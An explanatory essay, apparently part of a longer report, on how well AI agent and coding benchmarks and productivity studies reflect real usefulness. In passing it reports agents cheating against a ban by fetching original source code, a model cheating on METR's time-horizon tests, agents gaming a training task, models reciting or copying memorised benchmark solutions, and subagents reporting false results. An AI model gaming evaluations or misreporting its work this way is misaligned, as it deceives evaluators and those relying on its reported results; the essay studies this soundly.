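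Epoch AI expects agents to do similarly well on code they have never seen. A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time without much overall design. The objection has some merit. METR wouldn't count matching a thousand receipts as one long task, and a toolkit with 40 commands may be closer to 40 shorter jobs than its total length suggests.

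Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard for a harder version of the test, which leaves out the small programs. Each model tries to rebuild the other 15 programs three times in each of two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, for a total of 90 runs. Each run may use up to ten billion tokens and last up to seven days. The original study allowed one billion tokens for all but the large programs and set no time limit, so Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

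### The same model scores zero

A month before MirrorCode's launch, researchers at Meta and two universities published a very similar benchmark, but the results were very different. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 programs, using each program's documentation and a copy they could run but not read. No model fully rebuilt any of them. Opus 4.7, which later scored highest on MirrorCode, did best, but it passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

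Some of the 200 programs are very large, such as the video software FFmpeg. But the median has about 8,600 lines of code, roughly half as many as gotree, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A bigger difference may be that ProgramBench hides all its tests. On MirrorCode, an agent can see about two-thirds of the tests and score its program against them as often as it likes, so it always has a list of things left to fix. A ProgramBench agent can compare its program with the original, but it must think of the comparisons itself and decide when it has made enough. Opus 4.7 seems to have stopped too soon. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps and six hours per program, but on average it made 93 calls and spent $3.81. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap comes from hiding the tests. Still, someone who had heard only about gotree would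 have the opposite impression of the model from someone who had heard only about ProgramBench.

Yang and colleagues also gave four models internet access and forbade cheating. A panel of AI judges flagged cheating in between 20% and 36% of the runs by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are rough, but they are high enough that Carlini's decision to keep his agents offline looks wise.

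### Two questions without an answer key

These benchmarks test whether skill at one program extends to other programs. The closest direct test of whether it extends to open-ended work came from CRUX in the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote as they would review a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it.

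With this design, the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem. Ordinary peer review is less dependable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

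One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "persona", its stable habits of behaviour, by adjusting the numbers inside the model. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models become less accurate when new data stop resembling the old, and the agent had to design an alarm that detects this before anyone knows the right answers.

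Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, extra computing power for experiments, and full web access. It could also ask several AI reviewers for comments. The researchers intervened to repair a fault in the harness, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

The engineering went well. The agents debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The papers' authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

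But the authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1. In the tables paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that none could work. Viet Nguyen, who led the original study, called this "a huge leap". The only result he respected was an alarm that used just the model's predictions and beat two existing methods on artificial data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data.

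### Five reasons for the rejections

Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to five weaknesses. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires. For example, they tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented the weak negative results as findings.

The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism, mostly by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave those recommendations too much weight.

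The agents rarely changed course after reaching a dead end. In the study of tables, the agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It spent the rest of the week expanding on its negative result, although it could have started a subagent with no memory of the failures.

They also used their resources poorly. Both left more than half of their credits unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected it again.

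Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The agents reported their results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of cherry-picking, although seven of the 11 people surveyed expected it and GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated often enough to spoil METR's measurement of its time horizon. The agents gave up attractive claims when the experiments failed, and their final papers contained none of the false results that subagents had sometimes reported.

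### How far two rejections go

Both attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as 84%, calculated by the same method that gave the treasurer's wide interval after one success. The logs are more informative than the count because both agents failed in similar ways.

In a third run, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent its $3,000 in little more than two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had to write the paper on the last few hundred dollars. It found real data to work with, which the first agent had mostly failed to do, but its experiments were again too small and its paper again contributed nothing new.

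The judges were not neutral, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers, they had answered the same questions in their own way, and some had co-authored the evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the evaluation's core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team recruited collaborators with other views and asked them for predictions in advance. The median prediction was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the group as a whole did not consider failure certain.

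There was also no control group of good researchers with the same six days and budget, so the comparison is with papers that took months. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had only one question from a longer paper, and that the reviewers objected mainly to poor choices, which extra time wouldn't have fixed. This is plausible, given how much of their budgets the first two agents left unused.

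The harness may partly explain the poor results. A fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost part of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two papers were about equally poor, but two papers are too few to tell. Newer models may also do better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks after the study appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues could not use Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

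Despite these limits, the study is direct evidence against treating one feat as a sign of general ability. An older model had succeeded in the App Store experiment, which mostly the same team ran with the same harness. Predicting the research results from that success would have worked for the engineering but not for the papers.

### What the successes have in common

Agents have done best where somebody had already defined a correct result in detail and given them a way to check their progress.

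| Project | What counted as correct | Checks available during the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Compiling real C programs correctly | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Compiles Linux but can't replace GCC |
| vinext | Matching Next.js | Existing tests | 94% coverage, with security weaknesses |
| MirrorCode | Matching a program's output | About two-thirds of the tests | 17 of 25 rebuilt perfectly at least once |
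| ProgramBench | Matching a program's output | Whatever the agent devised | None of 200 fully rebuilt |
| Breathing app | Apple's approval | Apple's forms and review | Published |
| Research papers | Expert judgement of quality | AI reviewers | Both rejected |

Cursor's browser is harder to classify. Many browsers already exist, but Lin doesn't mention a test suite like Carlini's, and another agent judged his agents' progress. This may be one reason the browser was so rough, though a browser is also a very large project. Lin's agents had a firmer standard when they moved Cursor's own editor code from one web framework to another, because the new version had to do what the old one did. After three weeks, the new version was passing the company's automatic checks, although Lin thought it still needed careful review. Lattner expects rewriting and translating software to become routine work for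 AI.

People can sometimes supply the judgement that tests don't. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. On their own, both agents failed and gamed the task. One of them, Claude Code, succeeded when a person guided it, and the network it trained could solve kinds of problems that were not in its training data. The agent doesn't deserve sole credit for that result, but its first attempt doesn't show that it was useless either.

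A lot of valuable work can't be checked against a known answer. An agent can't run a test to find out whether a research question is worth a year's effort, whether a tenant should settle her case, or whether customers will want a product that doesn't exist yet. Keeping the charity's books can be checked only in part. The bank statement shows whether the sums agree, but no file shows whether a payment to the chairman's brother was proper. An agent that wrote Carlini's compiler might handle the sums very well, but the treasurer would learn almost nothing from the compiler about how well the agent would judge that payment.

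Most large projects mix both kinds of work, which limits how much agents can speed them up. Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If agents do half of a research project 100 times faster and people do the other half at their usual pace, the project goes only about twice as fast, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) is 1.98. If agents do 90% of it at that speed, the project goes about nine times as fast. The argument for slow progress therefore depends on how much of AI research is open-ended, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know.

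## Whether high scores on coding tests mean useful work

Most programmers fix bugs and add features to software that other people wrote, and they leave a detailed record of every change. This makes programming the best field for comparing scores on realistic tests with what happens when people use AI at work.

### How a bug report becomes a test

The best-known coding benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), consists of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each problem began when a user reported a fault on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Somebody then submitted a fix as a proposed change, called a pull request. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, accepted ("merged") it.

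Each task starts with a project's code as it was just before a human fixed a bug. The model receives that code and the bug report, and must change the code to fix the bug. According to OpenAI, two sets of tests decide whether it has succeeded. The first set fails on the old code and passes after the human fix, so it checks that the bug is gone. The second set passes both before and after the human fix, so it catches a change that repairs one feature but breaks another. The model must pass all the tests without seeing them.

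One problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. One of its functions solves equations such as xⁿ = a when only the remainder after division by some number p matters. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out and a user complained. The model has to make the function return the missing zero.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. The next year, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 that seemed fair, which became SWE-bench Verified. The best models could solve about half of these in early 2025, and the record was 80.9% in February 2026. Removing unfair problems may explain part of the rise since 2023, but most of it happened on the 500 that remained.

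### Flawed tests and remembered answers

Progress then slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

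The SymPy problem was among the flawed ones. The programmer who fixed the missing zero also fixed two other faults in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three. The benchmark's description mentions only one, so a model can do exactly what the user asked and still fail. In another problem, the tests require a function name that the description never gives.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble solving them. The flawed problems number 82, or about 16% of the full 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If the other problems are sound, a model that solved all of them would score about 84%, close to the record at the time. It could score higher only by guessing or remembering what the flawed tests required.

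Some models remembered details of the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling that a later version of the software had introduced a setting by that name. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of another problem and its solution when OpenAI gave it only the problem's ID. Flawed tests therefore lowered scores and memory raised them, but nobody could say by how much.

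OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. Based on these reviews, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

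The model with the record score of 80.3% passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. Models may have passed others by guessing well or by finding the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

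OpenAI had a motive to retire SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its existence. But OpenAI's case includes named problems that anyone can inspect, and the models it found had memorized answers included one of its own.

### Whether realism protects a benchmark

Much of the trouble with the SWE-bench family of benchmarks comes from their use of real software projects and bug reports. The projects are public, so models had seen the answers in training. People wrote the bug reports for colleagues who could ask questions. OpenAI points out that maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length before they agree on it, and that they write tests to check that particular change, not to recognise every other good solution. A benchmark includes the report and the tests but not the discussion.

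The charity's sandboxed bookkeeping test has the same gap, since the agent can't call the treasurer. MirrorCode avoids this by requiring a program's exact output, but few jobs have such a clear standard. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing, which should be fairer and harder to memorise than existing ones. Realistic tasks make a score more relevant to work, but the marking can still be wrong and may be harder to get right.

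### What maintainers thought of the patches

Even a sound set of tests checks only whether code works, but maintainers also care whether they will be able to read it in three years. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed fixes) for 95 problems. All the patches counted in the main result had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from an AI model or a person.

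The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. To adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose work maintainers would accept on 34% of problems therefore scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the automatic scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' verdicts, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem, despite passing the tests.

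METR doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But the models benefited because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect from a contributor. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

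There is weaker evidence that the maintainers' verdicts also improved about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the scores. The difference shrinks to four points, with a standard error of 12, among models that were the best available when they came out. The study therefore gives good reason to discount the scores from that period, but little reason to doubt that the models were improving.

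### The same job five times

METR's maintainers saw one attempt at each problem from each model. A company that uses an agent every day also needs to know whether it will do the same job equally well tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure this. One of their 12 measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task:

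consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose two agents each close the accounts of ten charities, and each gets 80% right overall. The first always succeeds with eight charities and always fails with the other two, so every task scores 1 for consistency, and the agent's overall consistency is 1. The second succeeds four times out of five with every charity, so every task scores 0.6², and the agent's overall consistency is 0.36. A treasurer could learn which accounts not to give the first agent, but she would have to check all of the second agent's work.

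Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were.

Accuracy rose a good deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Models mostly handled broken tools, but many did worse when somebody reworded the request. Their stated confidence became more accurate on average, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

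Neither benchmark tests programming, so the result may not apply to coding agents. The overall score also depends on how much weight each measure gets, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge is a subjective choice. For example, an agent loses points for solving a problem in a different order each time, which may not matter to a programmer who only wants the bug fixed.

They think coding assistants have spread despite imperfect reliability because a person checks the code before it takes effect. An unreliable assistant can still be useful if checking and correcting its work takes less time than doing the job without it.

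### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to find out is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI, or when. In three such trials at companies, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that developers with an early tool that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks. The trials included 4,867 developers, but the results were so noisy that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

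In the first half of 2025, the best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified without help. Yet in a trial METR ran during that period, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR now finds the slowdown a little less surprising, because maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

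METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. The larger problem is that many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI (METR, 2026).

The developers who gain most from AI have the most reason to stay out of the trial, which can make the average saving look too small. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and saves the rest nothing, for an average of 20%. If three-quarters of the first group refuse to join and everyone in the second group agrees, the average among participants is only 8%. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as concluding that developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year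 earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

Asking the developers who stayed away would not solve the problem, because METR has found that people's estimates of how much time AI saves them can be quite unreliable. Surveys that ask executives whether AI has raised their company's profits may be unreliable for the same reason. Profits also depend on prices, customers and competitors, so an executive would find it hard to isolate AI's effect even with the accounts at hand.

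### A company that wanted twice as many pull requests

Company records avoid the problem of self-report. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

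The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and with coworkers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave much smaller effects, one of them too uncertain to rule out zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods miss gains that grow with practice.

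Although a target like this encourages people to split one change into three, the engineers don't seem to have done so. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

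Much of the burden of this speedup fell on reviewers. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review makes an unreliable coding assistant tolerable, and it declined just as the assistant was writing most of the code.

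The company has had no obvious disaster so far, and its developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. But counts of undone changes miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. He and his colleagues also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and set no limit on developers' spending on it. Spending on one of its two main AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

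### From lines of code to apps that people use

More pull requests don't necessarily lead to more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through each stage of production. They matched every developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Matching is weaker than a randomised trial, because people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. But adopters' activity had not been rising faster than their matches' beforehand, and the researchers checked the method by also applying it to coding tools without AI.

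| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases, which are often quoted together, don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work unattended, because those agents can't release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, so the fairer comparison is 140% with 30%, which is still a large drop.

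Even some of the extra releases may have made little difference to anyone. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet; the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which a study like He and colleagues' can observe.

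Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is worthless without extra human effort. If the two inputs count equally, output at one stage is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the work arriving from the stage before, H is human effort, and all three quantities start at 1. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If H stays the same, doubling X raises output by 21%, and making X infinite raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but the example shows how a huge increase in code could produce a modest increase in finished software.

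The model fits the data, but Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity to match the shrinking gains, so its value can't also prove that human effort limits the gains.

### Four explanations for the gap

Whether the scores exaggerate what AI can do depends on why they differ from useful output. They do if the tests are lax. But if the cause is busy reviewers, the scores could be accurate and companies would still release little more software. Somebody who quotes the 30% figure to show that benchmarks are hype is assuming that lax tests explain the difference.

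Bad tests account for part of the gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' decisions. Researchers could measure how much by repairing the tests, running them on patches maintainers have already judged, and counting how many verdicts still differ. But bad tests can't explain why commits rose so much faster than releases, because that comparison doesn't use a benchmark.

Another possible explanation is that an agent may write good code without knowing why a particular project does things the way it does. This would fit the maintainers' complaints about conventions, the slowdown among METR's experienced developers, and the small gains in old code at He and colleagues' company. But the old code there also used older technology, which could be why the gains were small. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same problems twice, once with the project's written guidelines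 and a maintainer who answers questions, and once without either. They could then count the minutes of human help needed before each patch was fit to merge, and compare them with the time a person would take to write it.

There is more direct evidence that human review is the bottleneck. AI-written pull requests at the company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, although He and colleagues found no such increase. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, but notes that maintainers sometimes read code without leaving a comment.

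If review is the bottleneck, teams that receive extra reviewers should release more software even with the same AI tools. A company could test this by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams. It could also randomly assign AI-written changes to human or automatic review and count the faults and outages over the following year. If the two groups did equally well, much of the human review would have been unnecessary and the company could remove the bottleneck cheaply. More faults in the automatic group would mean that the time saved on review was lost later to fixing problems.

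Output may also lag because people need time to learn how to use a new tool. At He and colleagues' company, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and was roughly double after nine months. But the models were also improving, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. When they tested their method on a made-up model release in August 2025, it estimated as large an effect as for the real releases. A company could settle this by introducing AI to randomly chosen groups at different times and recording which model everyone used. If beginners and developers with nine months' practice then gained equally from the same model in the same month, the improvement would have come from the model. If the practised developers gained more, companies that have only just bought the tools could expect further gains even if the models stopped improving.

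## Whether tests built from paid work agree with one another

Since September 2025, several organisations have built tests from computer work other than programming, such as law, architecture, video editing and office chores. The best scores on these tests range from 3% to 85%, even though the models came out within months of one another. This spread suggests that realism alone doesn't give a clear picture of AI.

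| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional tasks from 44 occupations | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | 84.9% (at GPT-5.5's launch, 2026) |
| ShellBench | 100 everyday office tasks | The agent completes the whole task | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 tasks from professionals' projects | A program passes the whole result | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
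| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Most of three human judges think a client would accept the work | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| GDPx | Long assignments in 11 fields | The agent passes in one attempt, averaged over three | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from four simulated projects | AI judges pass the work on every check | 3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |

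Someone might think AI can already do most office work or almost none of it, depending on whether they had read only about GDPval or only about AA-Briefcase.

### 240 freelance projects

Most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, are jobs that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The two organizations recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the hiring website Upwork, paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work, and collected 550 projects. After adding some from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240.

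Each project consists of the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of them say yes. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still look unprofessional.

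In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six were fairly cheap, worth $1,720 of the nearly $144,000 total. Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 36% were incomplete. In one example, a video ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

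By July 2026 the rate was much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The figure for Fable 5 was originally 16.1% (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 when the testers had results for only 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

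The Center doesn't explain the later change to 15.8%, but the testers probably ran the missing 22 projects later and counted three more successes. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes, and 15.8% on 240 means 38.

This increase is too large to be luck, since the 95% interval around 15.8% runs from about 11% to 21%. But the testers had also improved the set-up by July, giving agents a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. An agent from 2025 might have scored above 2.5% under these conditions, so the increase isn't entirely due to better models.

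In November, Christiano cited a score of about 40% on a freelance benchmark, probably this one. If so, the best rate has more than doubled since July. But the highest rate in the Center's update is 15.8%, so the 40% figure relies on Christiano's account.

### One model, five scores

The best scores come from different models, which could explain part of the spread, but most of it remains when we look at a single model. GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of the tasks on ShellBench, according to Rubio-Licht's *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (2026). Its pass rate on Agents' Last Exam was 42.6%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. It scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 15.8% on a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. It can't have scored more than 12% on GDPx, because no model did.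 All these results come from the autumn of 2026.

Results from GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ even more, although both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's. In the table OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5.5, every model won or tied at least 67.3% of its GDPval comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 matched the professional on only 6.3% of projects.

Mazeika and colleagues think the kind of work explains much of this. They say GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own projects include a lot of 3D design, animation and audio, where an agent has to look at or listen to what it has made. Agents often failed because they couldn't check such work and correct it. Most of the early successes were in audio, images, writing and collecting data from websites.

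### A job with twenty parts

Strict marking also lowers scores. Suppose that closing the charity's accounts has 20 parts and that an agent gets each part right 90% of the time. The agent would score 90% if each part were marked separately, but only 12% (0.9²⁰) if all 20 had to be right, assuming that an error in one part doesn't change the chance of an error in another.

Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf, about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2%, which is about what a model would score if it had a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independent of the others.

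Agents' Last Exam reports both the share of tasks a model fully completed and its average score with partial credit. Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9% of the tasks, but its average with partial credit was 77.4%. The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed more tasks than GLM 5.3 (30.3% to 26.2%) but had a lower average with partial credit (48.4% to 54.4%).

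Strict marking only partly explains the 3% on AA-Briefcase, because the stronger models would have looked mediocre even under lenient marking. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that they passed only about 40% to 55% of the individual checks, depending on how many files a check required them to read. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

The parts of a job are rarely independent. An agent with a random 50% chance of passing each check would pass all ten on about one task in a thousand. Fable 5 may have passed more than half its checks, but its 3% rate of passing every check on a task still suggests that checks on the same task tend to be passed or failed together. An agent that misunderstands the request will fail many at once, while one that gets an easy task may pass them all.

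### The same task three times

A treasurer who needs the accounts every month cares how often the agent would succeed three times in a row. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 62.5% success rate would do so 24% of the time (0.625³).

GPT-6 Astra seems to have done much better than that on ShellBench. Rubio-Licht reports that its accuracy was 75% in one of the tests but dropped to 49% when the testers repeated it twice more. The wording is loose, but it could mean that Astra completed 75% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 49% every time. That would fit its overall score of 62.5% if Astra succeeded about half the time on the 26% of tasks it completed only sometimes. If 75% was instead the success rate in a single run and the attempts were independent, Astra would succeed three times in a row 42% of the time, which is below the reported 49%.

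Astra could probably do about half the tasks every time and about a quarter not at all. If its attempts had been independent, it would have completed 95% of the tasks at least once. METR similarly found that GPT-5's successes and failures near its time horizon tended to recur on the same tasks.

Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 64% of the time on a test of data analysis. It got 41% of the tasks right in all five attempts and 81% right at least once. If every attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, those figures would be 11% and more than 99%. A company could therefore truthfully advertise 41%, 64% or 81% for the same model on the same test.

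This is somewhat good news for users, who can learn which tasks to do themselves, but only if they can recognise failures.

### What the agent has to find out

The tests also differ in how much information they give the agent. According to Under30CEO, a business website, the research firm SemiAnalysis complains that GDPval's prompts include every necessary detail, whereas people in real jobs spend much of their time gathering information.

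SemiAnalysis designed GDPx to include that effort. In the finance assignment, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent must find the facts it needs in around 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. In both finance and law, nearly every model scored zero.

AA-Briefcase also makes models search for the information they need. Its files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. Artificial Analysis found that the stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. The checks may also have differed in other ways, so searching may not account for all of the drop. Even the full drop is far too small to explain the gap between GDPval and GDPx.

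Agents often leave out information they have already found. On ShellBench, agents got short requests and a jumble of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. In 51% of the failures, the agent left something out, and in 87% of those cases it had already collected the missing information.

Giving agents all the information a job requires doesn't guarantee a high score either. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers provided the briefs and files they had worked from, which were enough for a person to do the job. The index also excludes projects that required talking to the client. Agents still failed most of the projects.

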